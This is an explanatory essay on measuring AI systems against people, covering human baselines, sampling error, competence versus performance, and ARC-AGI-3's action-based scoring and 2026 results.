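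The Gemini score therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that the model solved a larger share of the tasks than the average paid tester did in a 90-minute session. The model also failed some tasks that at least two of those testers had solved. We don't know how many of the testers would have scored above 84.6% on the full set.

### How many people, and which people

ARC-AGI-2 had an unusually large number of testers, but no more than ten for any one task. If six of ten people solve a task, the observed success rate is 60%, but the rate among everyone they stand for could be quite different. A common formula for the range of plausible values is the Wilson interval:

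(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of people, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The results for an observed rate of 60% are:

| Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| 60 of 100 | 50% to 69% |
| 600 of 1,000 | 57% to 63% |

With a baseline of ten people, a model that solves such tasks 75% of the time could be well above the human rate or somewhat below it. Having few questions creates the same uncertainty. In the FrontierMath competition, o4-mini solved five of 23 questions, which gives an interval of about 10% to 42% for its solve rate. Its three-percentage-point lead over the average team is therefore little evidence that it is better, and Epoch AI calls the two roughly on par.

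In *H-ARC*, LeGris and Vong (2024) tested 1,729 people on the first version of ARC-AGI. They estimated the human average on the public evaluation tasks at 64.2%, with a range of 55.9% to 68.9%, so even with that many people they could not determine the average to within a few points.

The Wilson interval also assumes that the people are a random sample of the reference population, the group they are supposed to represent. In practice, researchers often test whoever is easy to find. Romero and colleagues mention graduate students, collaborators and online workers, and warn that samples in psychology come mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries. Testing more people of the same kind narrows the interval but doesn't make the sample more representative.

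*PICon* (2026), a test of whether AI characters contradict themselves under questioning, drew its human baseline from snowball sampling, in which participants help recruit others. The researchers stopped at 63 people, once the averages no longer changed much between waves of recruits. They acknowledge that this method limits how representative the group is. Averages can be stable within the participants' social circle and still be wrong for people outside it.

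Chollet and colleagues found no clear relation between performance and occupation, technical experience or mathematical background. This is some evidence that a different mix of professions would have produced similar scores. It is weaker evidence about people who would never sign up for a 90-minute test, or who live in countries with very different schools.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes testing a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. They would get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system. The result would be the percentage of people that the system outperforms on each of ten abilities. "Better than 70% of such adults at reasoning" is much easier to check than "human-level", though it still depends on a decision to leave out adults with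 less schooling. Romero and colleagues instead try to estimate how the whole world's population would do.

For specialised work, the reference population has to be specialists, and researchers often use the best of them as the standard. *TasteVal* (2026) tests how well AI systems choose and design machine-learning experiments. The researchers hired 24 people with relevant research experience and paid them to study the field of their task for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. These experts had the same time, computing power and AI model for writing code as the AI systems. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

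The best expert's score is a demanding standard, but it depends on how many experts take the test. If experts' scores were spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best of two would average 67 and the best of five 83, even though the five were no more skilled. Burnell and colleagues also note that it is hard to put a margin of error on a maximum. Luck can distort a high standard too. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives this as one reason ARC Prize changed the ARC-AGI-3 baseline from the second-best player to the median player.

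### Crowd workers who use AI

Many researchers recruit people through websites that pay workers to do small tasks, and these workers can now ask a language model for the answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers this way, 44 had noticed AI-generated responses. Nine of the surveyed researchers reported using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey. The paper also cites a 2023 estimate that 30 to 40% of crowd workers used language models to produce text, and a later study in which 34% of participants on one platform admitted using them for open-ended questions.

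The 44% is the share of researchers who noticed signs of AI use, so it doesn't measure what share of answers came from AI. Researchers with more than five years of experience noticed it more often (60%), which suggests that less experienced researchers miss it. The estimates also cover written answers, and the share may differ for visual puzzles or multiple-choice questions.

When workers secretly use AI, the human baseline moves towards the model's score. Suppose people score 60% on their own and a model scores 80%. If a third of the workers submit the model's answers, the "human" average rises to about 67%, and a third of the gap disappears. If the model were worse than people, the same workers would lower the baseline and make the model look better than it should.

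The survey's respondents had tried warnings, attention checks and disabling copy and paste, but a determined worker can get around them all. Warnings may even give some workers the idea. Testing people in a supervised room, as ARC Prize does, is more reliable but costs more and limits the sample to people who live nearby.

Participants can use AI if the baseline is meant to measure people who work with AI. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can build and improve AI agents, let its human participants use Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. Their scores are a reasonable standard for a company whose engineers already work this way, but are much less useful for finding out what engineers can do by themselves.

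### Items chosen to produce a gap

Recruiting the right people does not help if the choice of test items already decides the result. ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. For ARC-AGI-2, it removed tasks that people could not solve and tasks that computer programs had solved in a 2020 contest. This is a sensible way to find what AI systems still cannot do, but the size of the gap between human and AI scores on such a test partly reflects how the designers chose the tasks.

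As an extreme case, suppose that people and a model each solve 80% of a pool of 1,000 tasks, and that their failures are unrelated. If a designer keeps only the 200 tasks the model failed, people will score about 80% on the resulting test and the model will score zero. A second model that also solves 80% of the pool, but whose failures are unrelated to the first model's, will score about 80% on the test. It would look like a huge advance, although the two models do equally well on the original pool.

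Choosing tasks by human success has a milder effect in people's favour. Suppose one person in five can solve any given task in a pool, and ten people try each task. About 62% of the tasks will have at least two solvers and pass a filter like ARC-AGI-2's. The recorded success rate on those tasks will average about 28%, but new testers would solve only 20%. Designers can avoid this error by choosing tasks with one group of people and measuring the baseline with another.

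Declerck and colleagues discuss benchmarks in which people write questions to exploit a model's weaknesses. They find the approach appealing because these tests stay difficult for longer, but warn that it can give too much weight to rare cases. Someone comparing a model with people on ordinary work should choose tasks from that work, without first checking whether people or the model can solve them.

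### What a cheap baseline can support

An obvious objection is the cost. Payments to participants for ARC-AGI-2 probably totaled $60,000 to $120,000, judging by the number of sessions and the reward for each solved task. That excludes staff and the cost of recruiting the 30% of registrants who never came. Professionals who work for hours on a single task cost far more per answer than people who solve puzzles. If every benchmark needed hundreds of participants, many useful benchmarks would have no human baseline.

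Many claims don't need hundreds of participants. Two people who solve a task without help are enough to show that people can solve it. Before the first ARC-AGI competitions, two people tried the private tasks and scored 97% and 98%. Their scores were good evidence that people could solve the tasks, but poor evidence of how well typical people would do. LeGris and Vong later tested a much larger group, which averaged 64% on the public evaluation tasks, even though these are generally considered easier than the private ones.

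A small sample may also be enough when the difference is very large. If nine of ten randomly chosen people solve a task, the 95% confidence interval for the human success rate is about 60% to 98%. A model that succeeds 5% of the time is clearly worse than people at this task, and testing more people wouldn't change that conclusion.

| Claim | A baseline that could support it |
|---|---|
| People can do this task | Two people who solved it without help |
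| The model did better than these two engineers | The two engineers, with the same tasks and conditions |
| The model is far worse than most adults | About ten randomly chosen adults, if nearly all succeed |
| The model is slightly better than a typical engineer | Hundreds of representative engineers and many tasks |
| No person could do better | No sample is large enough |

*AppSci-Bench* uses a small human baseline. Two people tried each task, with a soft limit of four hours, and the researchers treat each attempt as a point of comparison, not as the best possible solution. The AI agent scored below the better of the two on most tasks, though neither side was consistently ahead. A developer can use this baseline to check whether the agent's results are in the same range as a person's, but two people per task are too few to show that the agent is worse than engineers in general.

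Researchers can also save money by testing people on fewer items, as long as they compare the models on the same ones. Publishing each person's answers is cheap too, and lets others calculate an average, a majority vote or a best score. If even a small baseline is not feasible, *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to explain why and to provide another comparison, such as the scores of earlier models or the judgment of experts. A claim that a model beats "humans" by two or three points requires a much better baseline, especially if someone will rely on it to decide whether a machine can replace a person.

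## When a failed test shows a missing ability, and when it does not

A good human baseline shows how far a machine's score falls below people's, but not why. A pupil who knows the capitals of Europe can fail a geography test because she is nervous or reads the test's language poorly. Her performance is how well she does on the test as given, while her competence is what she can do when conditions do not interfere.

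The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence and performance in 1965, and the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied it to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" by mistake still knows the right form, whereas someone who can't follow a conversation in Mandarin usually doesn't know the language. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall, but their poor control of their hands hides what they know. When psychologists used puppet shows to test this, the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support, as if surprised.

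Performance can also exceed competence, as when a student copies the answers or a model has memorised them. Mitchell's group found gaps in both directions when they gave people and three AI models simple grid puzzles and asked for the rule behind each answer. As she reports in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, when the grid was correct, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for models that received the grids as text. OpenAI's o3 once reached a correct grid by chance from a rule that did not fit the examples. When the models received pictures, they sometimes stated the right rule but produced the wrong grid, for instance by misjudging its size. Newer models have since replaced all three, but a test that scores only the grids can still overstate or understate competence.

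Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue that researchers who study language models readily suspect that a good score hides a lack of competence, but seldom that a bad score hides competence. Millière and Rathkopf see this as a sign of anthropocentric bias, which means judging a system by human standards without a reason for applying them. They suspect it comes from a reasonable wish to avoid anthropomorphism, the error of crediting a system with human qualities without sufficient evidence.

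### What can get in a model's way

An auxiliary factor is something that lowers performance but is not part of the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds in language models: extra demands of the task, limits on computation, and interference between mechanisms inside the model.

*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that extra task demands can hide an ability. Hu and Frank tested whether 13 openly available models could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In one version, they showed the model both sentences and told it to answer 1 or 2. In the other, they checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. The models generally did better in the second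 version, which doesn't require them to understand a question about grammar.

Hu and Frank had predicted that this gap would be larger in less capable models, just as complicated instructions trouble younger children more. They measured it in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers. Suppose that a small model scores 50% when it has to answer the question and 80% by probabilities, while a large one scores 90% and 95%. The gaps are

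small model: ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.5/0.5) ≈ 1.39

large model: ln(0.95/0.05) − ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 0.75

On grammar, word prediction and number-pattern analogies, the gap shrank as models grew. In one model tested at ten stages of its training, the ability also appeared earlier on the easier version. But the Pythia family of models mostly showed no such trend, and the result was not statistically significant on trick questions, such as how much a coat costs if a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat.

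The trick questions also show that an easier test can overstate a model's ability. Here Hu and Frank compared the probabilities of only two answers, the correct one ($1.50) and the tempting wrong one ($3). Small models slightly favoured the correct answer, but they gave much higher probability to odd answers that were not among the options. A model can therefore pass the two-option test even though it would hardly ever produce the right answer without being given the options.

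Limits on computation work differently. Many students can't multiply two long numbers in their heads but can do it easily on paper. Similarly, a language model often does better if it can write out intermediate steps than if it has to answer at once. Millière and Rathkopf also describe an experimental model by Geiping and colleagues that can repeat its internal computation before it answers, without writing anything down. One test sentence was about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big. The model favoured "jars" after a few rounds of computation and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more rounds. It learned nothing between the two answers, so the first was poor evidence that it couldn't solve the problem. That first answer would still be good evidence about a product that has to answer after a few rounds.

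The evidence for interference comes from modular addition, which is like addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on such sums and examined its inner workings. The network first memorised the sums in its training data, then developed a general method. For a while it had both, and the memorised answers kept spoiling its results on new sums until further training removed them. This shows that a network can contain a working method and still fail. It's much weaker evidence about any particular failure of a large language model, because few researchers can examine such a model as thoroughly as they can a small network that only adds.

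### Nested sentences

Lakretz, Desbordes and Hupkes (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, tested whether language models can keep track of one clause inside another. In "The keys that the man holds are...", "holds" has to agree with "man", and "are" with "keys". The four models they tested were almost perfect when the inner verb came soon after its noun, but fell below chance when three more words separated the two, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are..." (an example from *Language Models as Models of Language*, 2024). Guessing would give the right form half the time, so something must have biased the models towards the wrong one. People did better on such sentences, and Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the models had a weakness in processing sentence structure.

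In 2023 Andrew Lampinen objected that the people and the models had been tested under different conditions. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models saw the sentences without any preparation. Lampinen put a few worked examples before each test sentence. As Millière and Rathkopf report, the models he tested then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. Lampinen also reexamined the human results and, according to *Language Models as Models of Language*, found that even trained people seemed to perform near chance the first few times they saw a difficult structure.

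Lampinen's argument holds only if the examples showed the models what to do without teaching them the grammar. This is plausible, because a handful of sentences is unlikely to teach English grammar, but they might teach a narrower trick, such as which noun to match with the next verb. An experimenter could check this by using only simple sentences as examples and testing whether the models still improved on nested ones. The people's training may also have taught them more than what to do. And the success of the 2023 models doesn't prove that the four 2021 models had the same ability. Still, Lampinen did show that the original comparison was unfair, which is enough to undermine the conclusion about a difference between people and language models in general.

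One source of such unfair comparisons is what the philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, calls "anthropofabulation", or scoring a machine against an inflated idea of human competence. Someone who assumes that people parse nested sentences without effort will find a machine's errors more alarming than someone who has seen people's first attempts at them.

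### Letter analogies

The second dispute began when Webb and colleagues gave letter puzzles to GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and to 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In one example from *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), a b c d changes to a b c e, and the solver has to change i j k l in the same way. The last letter moves one place forward in the alphabet, so the answer is i j k m. GPT-3 did better than the students overall.

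The critics suspected that GPT-3 was repeating patterns from its training data, so *Response* (2023) introduced a made-up alphabet that begins x y l k w b f z t n j. Moving the last letter one place along this alphabet changes x y l k to x y l w, and b f z t to b f z n. Moving it two places gives x y l b and b f z j. Readers who try this will probably look back at the alphabet and count.

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell extended the test to later GPT models and to alphabets with symbols such as % and & instead of letters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) compares almost 1,900 human answers with more than 2,000 from GPT models for the simplest problems alone. People solved the new versions about as well as the old ones, while the models did substantially worse on the new versions. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a robust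 ability to make analogies.

Webb and colleagues replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the obstacle might be counting. When they let GPT-4 run code, which can count letters reliably, it solved the problems at a roughly human level and explained its solutions accurately. Without code, it did significantly worse. Millière and Rathkopf point out that people also have to keep track of steps in these puzzles, but find this easier because they can look back at the printed alphabet.

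Lewis and Mitchell had included checks in which the solver only had to name the letter after a given one in the new alphabet. These checks can show whether a solver understands the alphabet, but naming the next letter takes a single step, so a model could pass and still lose count over longer distances.

Whether Webb and colleagues' reply succeeds depends on what "analogical reasoning" includes. If it means finding the relation between two strings, their result is good evidence that GPT-4 could do it, because the model had to work out what to count before it could write the code. If it also means applying the relation reliably in unfamiliar material, then GPT-4 without code lacked the ability, and its trouble with counting only explains why. Mitchell uses the second meaning when she says that such changes should not affect a system that can robustly make analogies. Both meanings are reasonable,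 but a tester has to choose one before seeing the scores.

GPT-3 and GPT-4 are old models, so we can't infer much about current models from either result. But deciding what counts as part of the system being tested has become more important, because many models now come with code and other tools. For example, the harness can change a model's score on ARC-AGI-3 considerably.

### Competence by unfamiliar means

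Some critics accept that a machine succeeds at a task but deny that it has the ability, because it does not work the way people do. Millière and Rathkopf call this mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a method substantially different from the human one cannot show real competence, however well it works.

They propose judging a method by how general and flexible it is. A program that stored the sums of all pairs of numbers from 1 to 1,000 would answer every question in that range correctly, but it couldn't answer 1,001 plus 1. A network with a general method for addition could, even if no person had ever added that way. By this standard, only the network can add. A tester can tell the two apart by asking for sums outside the range, without knowing how people add.

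Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers can use human abilities as a starting template without requiring anything to match them to count as cognition. They are answering the objection that human cognition seems the only suitable yardstick, since people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and language models learn from text that people wrote. Their answer draws on the philosopher Ali Boyle, who treats human abilities as "investigative kinds", or starting points for research. Someone who wants to know whether insects can see, for example, might first look for a lens and a retina like ours. If they find an eye with hundreds of small lenses, they should revise their idea of an eye, not conclude that insects are blind. Similarly, researchers can look for something like human memory or planning in a model and change the concept as they learn what the model does.

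Boyle's approach rules out definitions that only a brain could satisfy. But it also requires anyone who revises the concept to justify the change, since a concept that changes with every new finding could end up fitting any system. Testing for generality helps prevent this, because a system can fail the test whatever researchers call the ability.

*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) argues that intelligence is the process of attempting, failing and revising, and that success alone, however general, isn't enough. On this view, a finished proof or painting is only a trace of that process. The paper describes the process by seven features: a solver makes and revises attempts, returns to the work over time, tolerates not knowing, responds to the material, judges which problems are worthwhile, answers to others, and changes through the work.

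Richardson and colleagues reject the demand that a machine use the same step-by-step procedure as a brain, which they call "hard equivalence", so this is not simply mechanistic chauvinism. Two systems are "weakly equivalent" if they give the same outputs, and "strongly equivalent" if they share the seven features, even if each realises them in its own way. They argue that a swarm of bees choosing a nest site also goes through the process, as does a slime mould finding an efficient network of paths.

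Their best evidence concerns Centaur, a language model that other researchers fine-tuned on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices in new tasks better than models designed for those tasks. Yet its predictions often still fit people's choices without the instructions or with misleading ones, which suggests that it doesn't use the instructions' meaning. Millière and Rathkopf could accept all of this, because a difference in process led to different behaviour under changed conditions, which a test of generality should detect.

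The two views differ on a system that solves every new problem at once, without visible attempts or revisions. Millière and Rathkopf would call it competent. Richardson and colleagues use "intelligence" for the process of trial and revision, not for a stored competence, so they would say that the system's answers alone do not show intelligence. Experienced doctors who recognise measles at a glance are a somewhat difficult case for this view. Richardson and colleagues could answer that the doctors went through the process while they were learning, but they would then need to explain why a model's training, which also consists of attempts and corrections, should not count in the same way. They accept that some machine learning involves this process, but stress that systems in use usually don't learn from their own work.

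The seven features are also hard to apply evenly. Richardson and colleagues object that no current system truly frames its own problem, because a person always supplies the goal. But in their example of framing in bees, natural selection determines what makes a good nest site, so the bees do not choose their goal either.

To show that machines lack a competence, Richardson and colleagues would need evidence that systems without the seven features fail at new problems that systems with them solve. Their proposed "process audits" could provide some. In one, the solver gets a problem with too little information for a single answer, and the tester records whether the solver notices. So far this is a theoretical proposal without results. Unless such evidence appears, their argument is mainly a recommendation about how to use the word "intelligence". Millière and Rathkopf also have to show that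 a model's success extends well beyond what it could have memorised, which is difficult when the model has learned from a large part of the internet.

### Limits on the machine

Researchers can also make the conditions of a comparison between humans and machines more equal by restricting one side. Computer programs that play video games against people may see the whole map at once and react faster than any person. Firestone suggests that these advantages could explain some of the programs' strange strategies. When DeepMind developed AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, it capped how many actions the program could take in a given time and made later versions view the map through a movable camera, as people do.

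Such limits are fair if they remove an advantage that is not part of the ability being tested. In a test of planning, a cap on actions is reasonable because a player with a poor plan could otherwise win through speed alone. The camera view is also reasonable, since a player who sees everything doesn't have to decide where to look. Making the program tire after an hour or click on the wrong unit as often as people do would only add human weaknesses. If the test is only of who wins, there is no reason to cap speed, because speed is part of how a player wins.

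| Limit on the machine | Question for which it is fair | Question for which it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Human reaction time | Who has the better strategy in a game? | Who brakes in time to avoid a crash? |
| Images blurred as the eye blurs them | Do people and machines interpret the same image alike? | Who finds more faults in a microchip? |
| No calculator | Who can do sums unaided? | Who keeps more accurate accounts? |

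The period over which a limit applies also matters. Under a cap of 300 actions a minute, which sounds human, a program could stay almost idle for 50 seconds and then take 280 actions in the 10 seconds that decide a battle. A cap on actions per second would prevent this.

Firestone describes an experiment in which giving machines a human visual limit changed the conclusion. Tiny alterations to a picture can make an image classifier mistake a cat for a dog, although people see no difference. The classifier receives every detail of the file, while the human eye loses some of it. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of the classifiers and looked for alterations that would still fool them. The altered cats now had features that looked doglike to people too, and people who saw them briefly often took them for dogs. Part of the apparent gap between human and machine vision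 had come from the eye rather than from later processing.

Researchers can also place the machine's restrictions on people. Some classifiers confidently label a pattern of meaningless bars "crossword puzzle". These classifiers have to choose from a fixed list of labels, whereas people can say that the pattern isn't anything. When Zhou and Firestone gave people a list as well, they chose the machine's label more often than chance would predict. This makes the machine's answer less bizarre, but it doesn't make a classifier without a "none of these" option any safer to use.

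Testing people and machines under equal conditions sometimes requires different materials for each. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply when the patch shrinks to a critical size. Image classifiers showed the same sharp drop when Funke and colleagues used the classifiers' own responses to choose the patches. In earlier tests, which used patches chosen to suit people, the classifiers' accuracy had fallen gradually, and some researchers had concluded that people and machines recognise objects in fundamentally different ways.

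### When an excuse becomes a hypothesis

If auxiliary factors can explain a failure, a machine's defender can always suggest another factor, such as a misread question, too little time or a poor prompt. Nobody can test every condition, so no failure would ever count against the machine. People who sell AI systems have a financial reason to argue this way.

The best protection is to require anyone who blames a failure on an auxiliary factor to predict when performance should recover and when it should not, and to have some evidence for the factor besides that failure. Hu and Frank's study meets this standard fairly well. Psychologists already knew that extra demands affect younger children more, and Hu and Frank predicted a corresponding pattern in models. The prediction could have failed, and they reported that it did for some models.

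The counting explanation for the letter puzzles makes predictions too. Code should help a lot on puzzles that require counting in a strange alphabet, and very little on puzzles that don't. Suppose that a model's score rises from 40% to 80% on the first kind and from 85% to 88% on the second. The extra gain is

(80 − 40) − (88 − 85) = 37 percentage points

which supports the explanation, although the second score had less room to rise. If code had improved a third kind of puzzle by 40 points as well, one with plenty of room to improve and nothing to count, then code would seem to make the model better in general, and counting would not explain much. The tester should also check that the code doesn't solve the puzzle for the model, for example by searching through possible rules.

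A search for better prompts needs even more care, because luck can look like recovery. Suppose that a model guesses on a test of 20 questions with two options each. The chance that it gets at least 15 right is about 2%. If someone tries 20 prompts and the guesses are independent, the chance that at least one prompt produces such a score is

1 − (1 − 0.0207)^20 ≈ 0.34

so about a third of such searches would appear to uncover a hidden ability in a model that has none. Testing the winning prompt on new questions would expose most of these cases. Millière and Rathkopf add that the most direct way to find out whether an auxiliary factor caused a failure is to look inside the model. They warn, however, that researchers can find a convincing mechanism there that contributes little to what the model does.

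If a test-taker still fails after researchers remove a suspected obstacle, the case for a missing ability becomes stronger. Chimpanzees who grow up around people don't learn to speak, but this could be because they have the wrong vocal tract. To get around this obvious obstacle, researchers in the 1970s raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases, but never the grammar that allows signers to build complex sentences.

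Firestone gives a similar example for machines. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different. The networks easily learned other relations, such as whether one shape enclosed another, but stayed at or near chance on this one. The experimenters had ruled out poor visual acuity, and people and networks had the same two answers to choose from. On one problem that people learned from six examples, the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone considered the likely explanations other than a missing ability and found that none accounted for the networks' failure. These networks are long out of date, and their failure is not evidence of what later designs can or cannot do.

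## A test scored in human actions: ARC-AGI-3

Most benchmarks compare people and machines by the share of questions they get right. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, also compares how many moves they need. It consists of 135 small computer games without instructions. Players have to find out what the controls do, how the objects behave and what counts as winning.

Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, players can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens until they act, so quick reflexes don't help. In the game ls20, for example, the player carries a symbol through a maze and has to change it to match a target before running out of energy. Each refuelling station works only once, which a player may discover by returning to an empty one.

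Games have at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned. An action is a move in the game, such as a key press or a click. Reasoning, running code and rejecting a plan before trying it do not count as actions. *ARC-AGI-3*, the benchmark paper, divides the games into 25 public ones, 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models and 55 that ARC Prize keeps for its contest.

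### The score

For each level that a system completes, its score is

level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

where h is the human baseline for that level in actions and a is the number of actions the system took. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. The designers squared the ratio because they thought that half the credit would be too generous. Levels that the system doesn't complete score zero.

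The benchmark paper is inconsistent about the maximum score for a level. Its formula caps h/a at 1.15 and then squares it, which would allow a score of 1.15² ≈ 1.32, but its text gives the maximum as 115%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* confirms the 115% maximum. The independent researcher Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, also applies the cap after squaring. A system therefore reaches the cap when it uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and saving more actions doesn't raise its score further.

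Later levels count more, because the weight of each level is its number. Here is an invented game with five levels:

| Level and weight | Human baseline | System's actions | (h/a)² | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 16 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 4.00 | 1.15 | 2.30 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 60 | 75 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 3.20 |

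The weights add up to 15, so the game score is

(0.25 + 2.30 + 3.00 + 2.56 + 3.20) / 15 ≈ 75.4%

The formula as printed in the paper would give 77.7%. If the system had failed level 5, it would have scored 54.1%. Even perfect play on the first four levels would then have earned at most 10/15, or 66.7%, because a second cap limits the game score to the weighted share of levels completed. The benchmark score is the average of all the game scores.

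### 100% of games, 42% of attempts

To set the baseline, ARC Prize tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco (486 according to the benchmark paper). They received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. People could try each game only once, so the results measure how they learn a new game. They got the same short prompt as the AI models, and nobody told them the test was related to AI.

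The researchers asked people to stop after 20 minutes on a game and cut them off after 30. They ignored attempts of 30 actions or fewer and sessions in which people rushed through games without much effort. This is a fairer way to count attempts than in the ARC-AGI-2 study, which counted an attempt whenever someone looked at a task for more than five seconds.

A game could enter the benchmark only if at least two people independently completed every level. ARC Prize therefore says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but its table of the 25 public games shows that people completed every level in only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

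| Game | Attempts | Full solves |
|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 |
| All 25 public games | 342 | 145 |

As with ARC-AGI-2, both figures are correct, because 100% is the share of games that at least two people solved and 42% is the share of attempts that succeeded. One game, lp85, accounts for 54 attempts, but giving every game equal weight raises the average success rate only to 45%.

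The 42% also does not reflect the many near misses. In the game lf52, four people completed all ten levels and another four completed nine. Some who failed might have succeeded with more patience, since unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes, compared with 8.1 minutes for successful ones. As in the ARC-AGI-2 study, the pay gave people a reason to skip hard games.

It isn't clear how well the 42% represents the other 110 games. The benchmark paper describes the public games as easier than the private ones, for both people and AI. But in its later testing policy, ARC Prize describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones.

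### From the second-best player to the median

At launch, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. The Decoder reported that ARC Prize left out the best player to avoid using an exceptional performance as the standard. On 14 April 2026, ARC Prize switched to the median player on each level and raised the cap on a level score from 100% to 115%, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026).

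ARC Prize changed the baseline because luck had too much influence. On at least one level, players had to choose between options before they could know which was better, and the wrong choice ruled out the shortest solution. If the second-best player happened to choose well, an equally clever player who chose badly lost points. The old cap also kept someone who easily beat the baseline on every level but one from reaching 100%, because their results on the other levels could not make up for the bad one.

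The new baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level, not among everyone who tried the game. If the number of finishers is even, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle counts. All ten players finished r11l, so its baseline represents a typical participant. Only two of twelve players finished sp80, so the baseline for its last level is the higher of their two counts, and the other ten players do not affect it.

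A score of 100% is therefore much better than what a typical participant would get. The median player on sp80 completed two of its six levels. Under the rules for AI systems, this player could score at most

(1 + 2) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) ≈ 14%

Changing the baseline also made no difference on the hardest levels, because when only two or three people finish a level, the median finisher is the second-best one. ARC Prize estimated that its two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point.

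### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

The best model at launch, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Two months later, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize stops a model on any level after five times the baseline number of actions, so a completed level earns at least (1/5)² = 4% for that level. A score near zero therefore means that the model completed very few levels, rather than many levels slowly. Completing only the first level of a six-level game at the human pace earns a game score of 1/21, or 4.8%. A model that did this in one game out of ten and completed no levels in the others would score about 0.5%.

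In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and requires a model to write down anything from earlier moves that it will need later. The "provider adapter" uses memory features designed by the model's developer. Astra's adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and shortens the record when it gets too long.

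With the standard harness, more reasoning raised Astra's score from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning turned off. At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

ARC Prize found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead in action efficiency even after AI systems learned to solve the games.

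ARC Prize's *Results* shows that other companies soon caught up. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.46% in October, and in November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 100.00%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) points out that GPT-6.2 needed the provider adapter. Its score is therefore comparable with Astra's 99.9% rather than Astra's 62.7%.

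Some recent models still do badly on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81% in October, although it solved 78.1% of ARC-AGI-2. But small systems designed for these games can do well. ARC Prize's contest requires entries to run without internet access on a single graphics processor within nine hours. Faisal reports that the winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%.

### What had the low scores shown?

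The low scores at launch could have meant that models were bad at learning unfamiliar games, or that something else, such as difficulty with perception, lowered their scores. People saw coloured pictures, but a developer can also send a model each frame as 4,096 numbers, a format in which few people could find their way through a maze.

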